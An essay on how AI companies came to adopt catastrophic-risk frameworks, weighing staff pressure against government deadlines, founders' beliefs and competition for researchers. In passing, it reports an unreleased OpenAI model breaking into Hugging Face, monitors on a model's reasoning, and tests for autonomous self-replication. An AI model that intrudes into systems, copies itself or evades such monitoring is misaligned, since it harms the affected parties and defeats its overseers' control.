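# Staff pressure inside AI companies and the adoption of catastrophic-risk frameworks

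## What are catastrophic-risk frameworks, and how could staff cause a company to adopt one?

A catastrophic-risk framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what safeguards or limits on development will follow if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy.

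The first companies to publish a catastrophic-risk framework did so voluntarily, which is a little odd because a framework limits a company's own product. One explanation is that employees brought this about by drafting the policies, arguing for them, resigning, signing letters or choosing where to work. There are other explanations, and telling them apart takes some care.

### The parts of a framework

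Most frameworks have five parts: capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards), tests of whether a model has reached them, the safeguards themselves, a rule for when to stop, and a person or body that decides. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a useful example because a model has reached it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model counts as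 Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important computer systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on those tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This uncertainty was enough to trigger the framework; OpenAI did not need to show that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and set monitors to check its written reasoning for signs of risky action. It also paused internal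 uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, but did not halt the whole project. By mid-September OpenAI had released the model.

Under these frameworks, employees produce most of the evidence and company leaders make the decisions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar process, in which staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk.

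Stop rules vary most in how strongly they bind companies. All twelve policies METR compared include some safeguards on release, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Even where a rule exists, it may lack detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds, which suggests that the company worked out much of its response to Astra after it already had the model. Anthropic's original promise was firmer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and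 it no longer commits to doing the latter on its own.

These frameworks change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own, and in late September it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a way to codify its newer practices.

### Catastrophic risk and present harm

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass deaths, very large damage or loss of human control over AI, up to human extinction. Present harm means harm from AI systems already in use, such as bias, injury to users, copyright infringement or surveillance. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risk, and the dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

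Companies set very different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. Anthropic has in mind "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that maps the company's practices onto Californian and European law, uses a legal definition of severe risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A bad industrial accident could meet that threshold without destabilising global systems.

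The words "single incident" probably matter more than the numbers. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides over a year, the death toll would be twice the threshold, but the harm would arguably fall outside the definition because no single incident caused all the deaths. Present harms tend to be spread over many people and many days in this way.

Companies also choose which harms their frameworks cover, and they revise those choices. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, meaning the use of AI to manipulate opinion, from its framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned the problem to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, covers harmful manipulation. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA both include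 unlawful discrimination, a present harm. But by METR's count those two are among the three companies whose policies have no capability thresholds, so none of the twelve appears to tie a threshold to discrimination. Anthropic handles such concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. A company can therefore take bias seriously without setting a threshold at which a finding of bias would delay a model.

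### Which staff, and how many

Safety staff are employees whose job is to study, test or reduce the dangers of their company's models. The most recent estimate of their number comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which relays the figures, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

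I would treat the columnist's estimate of the share of staff who do safety work as rough, since Mentat objects that it doesn't clearly define safety work. For example, it's unclear whether an engineer who trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents would count. Still, the companies' recruitment gives little reason to expect the share to rise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, found that over a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

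Headcount is a poor measure of leverage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes the influential employees as a small group of elite researchers whom the companies need in order to build better models, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many people outside safety teams have also joined in. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", well over twice the number of safety staff in Olson's count, although that count left out most of Google. The relevant staff are thus the few who write and run the safety tests, plus a larger number of researchers and engineers whose departure would hurt the company.

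### Four channels of influence

Drafting a framework is the least visible way for staff to influence a company's decision to adopt one. OpenAI's Preparedness team introduced the company's framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Whoever drafts such a document proposes the thresholds and the tests for reaching them, and a chief executive may well defer on both. However, drafting is weak evidence of pressure, since employees also write documents at their employer's request.

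The next two channels are voice and exit, the economist Albert Hirschman's terms in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) for two ways people respond when a firm, organisation or state disappoints them. Voice means trying to change it from within by argument, petition or public complaint, and exit means leaving. In an AI company, voice ranges from a remark in a meeting to an open letter, and exit usually means resignation.

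Easy exit can weaken voice. Complaining takes time and effort and may get a person into trouble, whereas leaving, Hirschman wrote in a later essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, generally has no such drawbacks unless loyalty gets in the way. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first. Parents who mind most about a failing public school move their children elsewhere, and the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. If the researchers most worried about catastrophe leave a company, those who remain are on average less worried, and its leaders may face less pressure from staff.

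Exit options may instead make staff more likely to speak up. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021), a study of public health services, considers both the hypothesis that more exit options reduce voice and the rival hypothesis that people speak up less when they have no choice. An AI researcher with three job offers can complain with little to fear, and a manager has reason to listen. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company can replace the person and on how the person leaves. Hirschman observed that a sufficiently spectacular exit comes close to voice, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026 fits this well. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Coxon announced his decision in a widely shared post about the danger of human extinction.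 According to Curi, several colleagues still at Anthropic then endorsed his concerns.

The last channel is candidates' choice of employer. It can lead a company to adopt a framework even if no one complains, because leaders may expect good candidates to prefer a company with a credible safety policy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. However, safety is hard to separate from other reasons for choosing an employer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some leading engineers, but also credited researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of Claude among developers.

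### Telling pressure from agreement

Staff pressure here means action by employees that makes leaders adopt or keep a policy when they otherwise would not. Suppose a founder believes that AI could kill everyone, hires people who agree and asks them to write a policy. Those employees wrote the policy but did not exert pressure, because the founder would have given other employees the same instruction. This could happen, since some leaders say they have such fears. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. But a leader who sincerely wanted a framework may want to loosen it three years later, and staff who prevent that have exerted pressure.

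Four kinds of evidence help to separate the two:

- The order of events. Staff should have made the demand before the company changed course, and leaders should have been resisting or ignoring it until then.
- Internal documents. Emails, minutes and early drafts can show what leaders intended before anyone objected.
- Testimony against interest. An executive who admits to having given way is more believable than an employee who claims a victory, and an employee who concedes that the leaders had already agreed is more believable than a press office.
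- Concessions that cost the company something, in money, time or computing power. A cheap promise is compatible with almost any motive.

OpenAI's change of position on regulation in 2026 shows how much such evidence can establish. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that employees' political donations were already at odds with their leaders' politics. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers had openly criticised the group, and that the company came to support bills in Illinois and California. The order of events is consistent with staff pressure, but the testimony is less clear. Employees say they helped to push the company, while its spokesperson credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology, and each account favours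 the people giving it. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That complaint is stronger evidence because the source had no wish to flatter the researchers, though the source was also outside the company. Staff very likely made some difference, but it is hard to say how much, since other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to political backlash and to safety incidents.

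Serious concessions show that a company is committed to a safety change, but not whether employees asked for it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs, along with a pause of about two weeks in some training. Constantin traces the new rules to the Astra finding and to an episode in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

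Any claim for staff pressure therefore has to beat four rivals:

- Governments asked: sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.
- Companies feared regulation, and hoped that rules of their own would forestall a law or shape it.
- Incidents frightened leaders into action, as the Hugging Face breach seems to have done.
- Leaders already believed in the danger and would have acted anyway.

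The other explanations for why companies adopt frameworks are linked to staff pressure and to one another. California now requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so a company that adopts one today may be doing so to obey the law. But GovAI notes that the early voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If employees brought about the first frameworks, they also indirectly influenced these laws. The early adopters are the best place to look for staff influence, because in 2023 no such law yet gave companies another reason to act.

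## How did the frameworks come about, and what part did staff play?

Anthropic adopted the first catastrophic-risk framework in September 2023, building on an idea that a few people outside the AI companies had been developing since late 2022. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Most other companies waited until early 2025, when a deadline in an agreement with governments arrived. Employees wrote much of the text, but there are few signs that they had to win over reluctant leaders.

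### The idea takes shape at ARC Evals

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had founded. Her project there, ARC Evals, later became METR. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she recalled that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk began thinking in late 2022 about what an AI company should commit to and where tests of dangerous abilities fitted in.

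They first thought that a company should write a safety case, a documented argument that its model is safe enough, and have it reviewed. They then considered a common standard that would tell every company which tests to run, when to run them and what to do about the results. This proved hard to write because the same precaution is much harder for some companies to take than for others. For example, Google already had a team with isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, but OpenAI did not. A standard that allowed for every case filled up with exceptions, and a simple one was far stricter than necessary. ARC Evals therefore let each company name its own red lines and hoped that outside pressure would tighten them. That decision probably made adoption easier, and it helps explain why the frameworks differ so much.

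The idea's designers had a stricter target than anything companies later signed. Barnes told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they had wanted to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%. With several companies developing AI, each would have to stay a little below that figure, and any single release would probably have to stay below 0.1%.

Barnes was presenting this work before any company had a framework. Her slides for a conference on effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023), included the test question of whether a given model posed an existential risk. She worked backwards from that risk to the tests. Nobody inside a company had to add the focus on catastrophe, because it was there from the start.

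Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, as he recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, serve as a trial of practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about how dangerous the models were. Getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal, although many critics assumed it was.

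The group published its own explanation, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy came out. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design", and thanked Karnofsky and another colleague, Chris Painter, for help with framing and language. It had designed the policies as a first step that safety-minded companies could take themselves, not for policymakers. A month later, the group edited the text after readers objected that it might make such policies look like a good substitute for regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano also argued that voluntary policies could reduce risk a great deal but could not replace rules that bind everyone.

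None of these people worked for a company that adopted a framework in 2023, so they fall outside the usual meaning of staff, but they had ties to Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both companies through her. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum discussion of the policy. Anthropic's board must consult that trust before changing the framework. Both companies had also given Barnes's team early access to their models for testing.

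Barnes has concluded from this that people who join AI companies hoping to change their colleagues' views have a bad track record, and that outside influence has a much better one. She said this to 80,000 Hours while arguing that more researchers should work at outside organisations like the one she runs, which is a reason to discount her view somewhat. But the history of the frameworks fits it. By mid-2024 policy took up only about a tenth of METR's effort, mostly one person's time, yet METR had shaped the best-known safety policy in the industry.

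### Anthropic adopts it first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In that first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each higher level. It said it would test its models whenever effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.

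On the policy's first page, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. When it announced the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the broader idea, but named none of its own employees as drafters. Barnes, in turn, told AXRP that Anthropic had been excited about something similar and had done some independent work, while ARC Evals had supplied most of the idea of organising a policy around red lines. Each side gave the other credit that it could have claimed for itself, so their accounts are fairly believable where they agree.

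ARC Evals also worked on the details. Anthropic consulted it and Christiano on how to test for autonomous replication, meaning whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. The warning threshold was a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. One participant in the discussion under Christiano's post wrote that "we helped draft" the method for finding out what a model can do at its best. Under this method, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and testers would spend about $1,000 on computing power for each task. These details affect how early a warning comes. With a 90% pass mark, a model that completed a dangerous task half the time would have failed it.

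Karnofsky had expected companies to push back on whatever they could not achieve, and METR's work included finding the hurdles inside each company and getting a policy past them. This sounds like negotiation over what the policies would require. Anthropic's leaders, however, advocated for their company's policy. The board formally approved it, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, promoted it to the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). He hoped it would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so one could call them staff who had gained the power to decide, but their own employees did not need to force a framework on them.

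Government influence is harder to rule out. In July 2023 the White House had announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, and Anthropic acknowledged that its precautions for existing models overlapped substantially with them. Those precautions included publishing information about each model, keeping a policy on acceptable use and giving users a way to report dangerous outputs. Anthropic had also already promised to guard its model weights. The newer parts were the precautions for more dangerous models and the promise to pause if those precautions were not ready. These parts are close to what Barnes attributed to ARC Evals.

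The British government was meanwhile preparing the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it asked companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. In its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies, agreed that they were important and said it wanted every leading developer to adopt one. It then added, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". It is unclear whether "this" refers to the government's support or to Anthropic's own belief in such policies, but the dates favour the second reading. According to *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Britain's science and technology department issued its list of best practices in October, after Anthropic had published its policy. Officials could have privately asked for such policies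 earlier, but Christiano's group had been working on the idea since the previous year.

The framework also gave staff some influence. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after it came out and joined full-time in January 2025. He says it was hard to make models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and get the same rules applied on partners' platforms. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Because the company had publicly committed to the goal, those working on it could ask for help, and anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as robust without something very like the policy. If he is right, safety staff owe part of their present influence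 to a framework they did not have to fight for.

### OpenAI follows within three months

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 6 December, the date of Kaplan's statement, Mądry submitted his own to the same Senate forum. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said the company was driving its work on catastrophic risk through this team. Three days later, in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he called it "a new team I'm building".

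OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. OpenAI (2023) wrote at the start that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had fallen "far short of where we need to be". The team would rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Mądry told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that his team would report monthly to the company's new internal advisory group. The chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues would decide on releases, but the board could reverse their decisions.

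A month earlier the previous board had dismissed Altman, who soon returned, and the company had then overhauled the board. That crisis may have affected how much power the board received under the framework. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) led with the board's power to overrule Altman. But the crisis cannot explain why OpenAI was writing a framework, because OpenAI had already formed the team in October and told the British government about a Risk-Informed Development Policy in its proposal for the Bletchley summit. It preferred that name to "responsible scaling" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale.

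Several other causes could explain why companies adopted the frameworks. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its example had encouraged both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. METR was also involved. Barnes recalled that it had been talking to various companies, encouraging them and even helping to manage the work. In September 2023 METR had called it realistic to expect more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which suggests that it knew other policies were in progress. OpenAI's definition of catastrophe also resembles Anthropic's. It includes the same "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, but replaces Anthropic's thousands of deaths with severe harm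 to, or the death of, "many individuals".

OpenAI's staff did not simply copy Anthropic. Barnes thought the red lines in other companies' policies were less clear than those in Anthropic's. For example, OpenAI's section on security gave her the impression that the company was promising good security but not promising to stop if its security fell short. A promise to stop would have cost the company more than any other part of the design.

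Employees wrote OpenAI's framework, but they did so in a team that the company had created for such work, under a head who had come from a university. There is no good evidence from these months that leaders had first refused. DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to 'override' the CEO's model release decisions* reports that Mądry hoped other companies would adopt his team's guidelines, as one would expect if his employer already backed them. Employees may well have pressed for the team before October, but the way the company set up its policy shows little sign of that pressure.

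### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR seems to have been less involved in this one. Barnes admitted that summer that she had not read it closely, and that she knew Anthropic's policy best because she had been more involved in it. Google's own researchers presumably did more of the work. There is far less first-hand testimony about the drafting than there is for Anthropic, so it is much harder to tell whether they persuaded their leaders to adopt the framework. The leaders also had less reason to object than most, because strict security was one of the expensive parts of a framework and Google already had much of what it would need.

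In the same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind is very unlikely to have written its whole framework after the commitments appeared, since both were published that month. But officials and companies negotiate such texts in advance, and a company that expects to sign one has a good reason to publish early and look like a leader. The timing alone doesn't show whether Google's executives planned the framework before they expected to sign the commitments.

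### The wave around the Paris summit

METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies. By March 2025 it was comparing twelve. Meta had published its framework by 3 February 2025, according to the dates in the *Responsible Scaling Policies* index on the online forum LessWrong. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere published theirs around the same time, and xAI produced a draft. METR also listed documents from IBM and Samsung, which it described as responses to the Seoul commitments but did not include among the twelve.

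The table lists each adoption with the nearest government event. The last column shows how many of nine elements METR found in each policy in March 2025. The elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. METR based the list on the first three policies, so it was almost certain to find all nine in them.

| Date | Company | Nearest government event | Who shaped the policy | Elements (of 9) |
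|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | White House commitments (July 2023); British request for policies (autumn 2023) | Christiano and ARC Evals, with Anthropic's leaders in favour | 9 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Bletchley summit (November 2023) | Mądry's Preparedness team | 9 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Probably its own researchers, with a smaller role for METR | 9 |
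| Around February 2025 | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere | Paris summit (February 2025), the Seoul deadline | Little first-hand evidence | Microsoft 9, Meta 8, Amazon 8, xAI 5, Cohere 3 |
| By March 2025 | G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | Same deadline | Little first-hand evidence | G42 9, Magic 7, Naver 5, NVIDIA 3 |

### Testing the staff explanation against the dates

If safety staff brought about the frameworks, companies with many safety staff should have adopted them early, and companies with few should have adopted them late or never. If government deadlines brought them about, companies of every kind should have published frameworks shortly before a deadline, and adoption should have slowed afterward.

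The early adopters fit the staff explanation fairly well. Nearly all the safety staff in Olson's 2026 count worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul deadline had any force. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also made White House commitments in July 2023 but published no framework for another year and a half, so a general government request was evidently not enough to make companies publish one.

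However, the same three companies were also building some of the most capable models, so they had more reason than the rest to think about dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with Barnes's team, and Anthropic's founders believed in the danger. Leaders who take catastrophe seriously may both hire safety researchers and approve a framework. Olson's figures also come from three years after Anthropic's policy, and by then the frameworks had created jobs for people to run the tests. The correlation is real, but staff pressure and leaders' existing agreement explain it about equally well.

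The later adopters fit the deadline explanation much better. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025. In December 2025 it counted the same twelve companies. Staff pressure is an unlikely explanation for why companies from South Korea to the United Arab Emirates adopted frameworks in time for one summit and no others followed in the next nine months. xAI also produced a framework, despite its tiny safety staff. It is the only clear case of this, because nobody seems to have counted the safety staff at most of the other companies.

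The deadline had no legal force. Twenty companies had signed, including those that joined later. Even if all twelve companies on METR's list had signed, along with IBM and Samsung, at least six signatories had published nothing that METR listed by March 2025. Those that kept the promise must have had a reason other than the law. Customers and investors might have cared, or a company may not have wanted to look worse than its rivals. Employees could also have had a say at this stage by reminding their leaders of the public promise, though that would be a smaller achievement than persuading them to make it.

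A deadline can still produce a thorough document. METR found all nine elements in the policies of Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, although both published late. Cohere and NVIDIA had three each. A government can get companies to publish something by a certain date, but the content depends on people inside each company or outsiders who help them. If staff influenced the later frameworks, they most likely did so by shaping this content, but there is less testimony about this than about any other part of the process.

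### xAI and its critics at rival companies

xAI's framework is a useful case because the company had few safety staff of its own to press it. Its draft of February 2025 was noncommittal. It outlined procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and METR found in it no conditions for halting the release or the development of a model. In July 2025 researchers at rival AI companies publicly criticised xAI's approach to safety. These critics had no power over xAI's leaders, but they belonged to the same small profession from which it had to recruit.

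By December 2025 xAI had replaced the draft with a final version. METR found that this version added conditions for halting a release and some form of accountability, but dropped the timetable for testing and still lacked conditions for halting development. On this count xAI went from five elements to six. The wording remained loose, with the final version outlining procedures that xAI "may utilize".

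The criticism came before xAI's final framework, but it may not have been the cause. xAI had labelled its first version a draft, so a final one was due in any case. Governments were also introducing rules. By December METR was comparing the policies with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frameworks, both of which deal with risk thresholds. NVIDIA, a rough comparison, was not the target of the July criticism, yet METR's count for it rose from three elements to five between the same two editions. Cohere and Meta each gained one. Either companies were revising their frameworks anyway or METR was reading them more generously, and both possibilities weaken the case for peer pressure. The critics may have hurried xAI along or influenced which clauses it added, but if they were aiming for firm commitments, they got little.

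### Which adoptions staff explain

Staff authorship explains the content of the first three frameworks better than it explains the decision to adopt them. Researchers, either at the companies or at ARC Evals, chose the tests and thresholds. Anthropic's leaders wanted a framework, so pressure from employees was probably unnecessary. OpenAI's case is less clear. Within a few months its leaders had a rival's example, a British request and encouragement from METR, all of which would have helped any employees arguing for a framework. The dates are consistent with Google DeepMind responding to its own researchers, its two rivals or the coming summit.

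The Seoul deadline explains the frameworks published around the Paris summit better than staff pressure does. The deadline would probably have led to most of them even if no employee had asked for one, and several of the companies might still have no framework without it. Critics may have influenced xAI's final version, but xAI had already committed to having some kind of policy in its draft.

Within days of Anthropic publishing its policy, however, British officials were calling on other developers to propose similar ones, as Kaplan told the Senate, and Barnes saw the Seoul commitments as a continuation of that push. If Anthropic and ARC Evals had not produced a working example, governments would probably still have asked companies for commitments in 2024, but these might have looked more like the White House commitments, with tests and security measures but no level of ability at which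 a company has to stop.

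## Does competition for safety researchers push companies towards safeguards?

Employees can influence a company without asking it for anything, if its leaders expect them to care about safety when they choose where to work. This recruitment explanation for the frameworks has four steps:

1. Few people have experience of building or testing the most advanced models, and a company cannot quickly train more.
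2. Some of these people prefer a careful employer, strongly enough to turn down a somewhat better offer elsewhere.
3. A company publishes a safety commitment, and so hires or keeps people it would otherwise have lost.
4. Its rivals adopt something similar to keep their own staff.

The scarcity of talent is the easiest part of the argument to establish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a relatively small group of people who can train and improve the leading models, and whose presence helps a company attract more recruits. Some of them consider safety when they choose an employer. Fortune (2024) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic that year to focus more on safe AI, and that Jan Leike, who had complained about OpenAI's safety culture, also joined Anthropic.

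It is harder to show that safety commitments attract recruits, or that rivals copy the commitments for that reason. There may be no demand, refusal or concession for an outsider to find. An executive who approves a framework partly to help recruitment also has little reason to say so, because candidates would then trust the framework less.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a well-known account of how one company's safeguards spread to others. In an interview with Big Technology Podcast (2025), he contrasted a "race to the bottom", in which companies release models as fast as they can, with a "race to the top", in which one company sets an example and others follow it. He said everyone loses in the first and benefits in the second, whichever company wins. His main example of a race to the top was the Responsible Scaling Policy.

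Amodei said Anthropic discovered, in the months after it published the policy, that people inside other companies were trying to publish their own. He said Anthropic's example "gave those people permission", because they could now tell their leaders that a competitor was already doing it. This is the most direct testimony that staff elsewhere asked for an equivalent. However, it is second-hand, it doesn't identify the people or the companies, and it makes Anthropic look good. It is somewhat more believable because Amodei credited the rivals' employees for trying and did not claim that Anthropic had inspired them.

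His account also involves a different kind of pressure from the recruitment explanation, since nobody threatens to leave. Employees get a better argument for a framework, because an executive who fears that it would put the company at a disadvantage can see a competitor accepting the same burden. That argument would help even if every employee planned to stay. OpenAI's leaders could have responded to the competitor's example, to a fear of losing staff, or to both.

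Amodei overstated how quickly other companies adopted frameworks when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI did, but Meta, Amazon and Microsoft waited for the Seoul deadline. All three were also recruiting AI researchers in 2023. If competition for staff were the main force, at least one of them should probably have adopted one sooner.

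### Where researchers move, and why

The best-known figures on movement between the companies come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers using public LinkedIn profiles. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also had the highest share of new employees who were still there after two years.

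SignalFire's 2026 report did not update these company-by-company figures, but that August Zeki Data, a British firm that analyses talent, produced a different measure, which Nolan reported. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies to compare how many joined each company with how many left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joiners per leaver (Nolan, from Zeki) |
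|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

These numbers show that Anthropic was very good at attracting and keeping people, but not that its framework was the reason. The retention figures are particularly weak evidence for that. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, so the policy could have helped to keep these people but not to attract them. Google DeepMind kept almost as many despite having no framework until May 2024, while OpenAI, which adopted one in December 2023, kept far fewer.

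Growth explains a lot of the difference in joiners per leaver. Nolan reports that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% a year at Google DeepMind. Suppose two companies with those growth rates each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them. The faster-growing one must hire 1,620 people and the slower one 370, so they have about 16 and 4 joiners per leaver, even though their employees are equally likely to leave.

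Company size also affects the movement ratios. If a company with 2,000 engineers and one with 500 each lose 2% of them to the other, 40 people move one way and 10 the other. SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for this. It cautioned that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

People mostly gave reasons other than safety for these moves. SignalFire cited factors such as researchers' freedom and the popularity of Claude, but not safety. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's researchers also pointed to DeepMind's tighter publishing rules, which included a six-month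 embargo on some papers.

Of the people in these jobs who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta had a framework by then but was not known for caution, so if safety were the main consideration, we would not expect it to attract nearly as many people as Anthropic.

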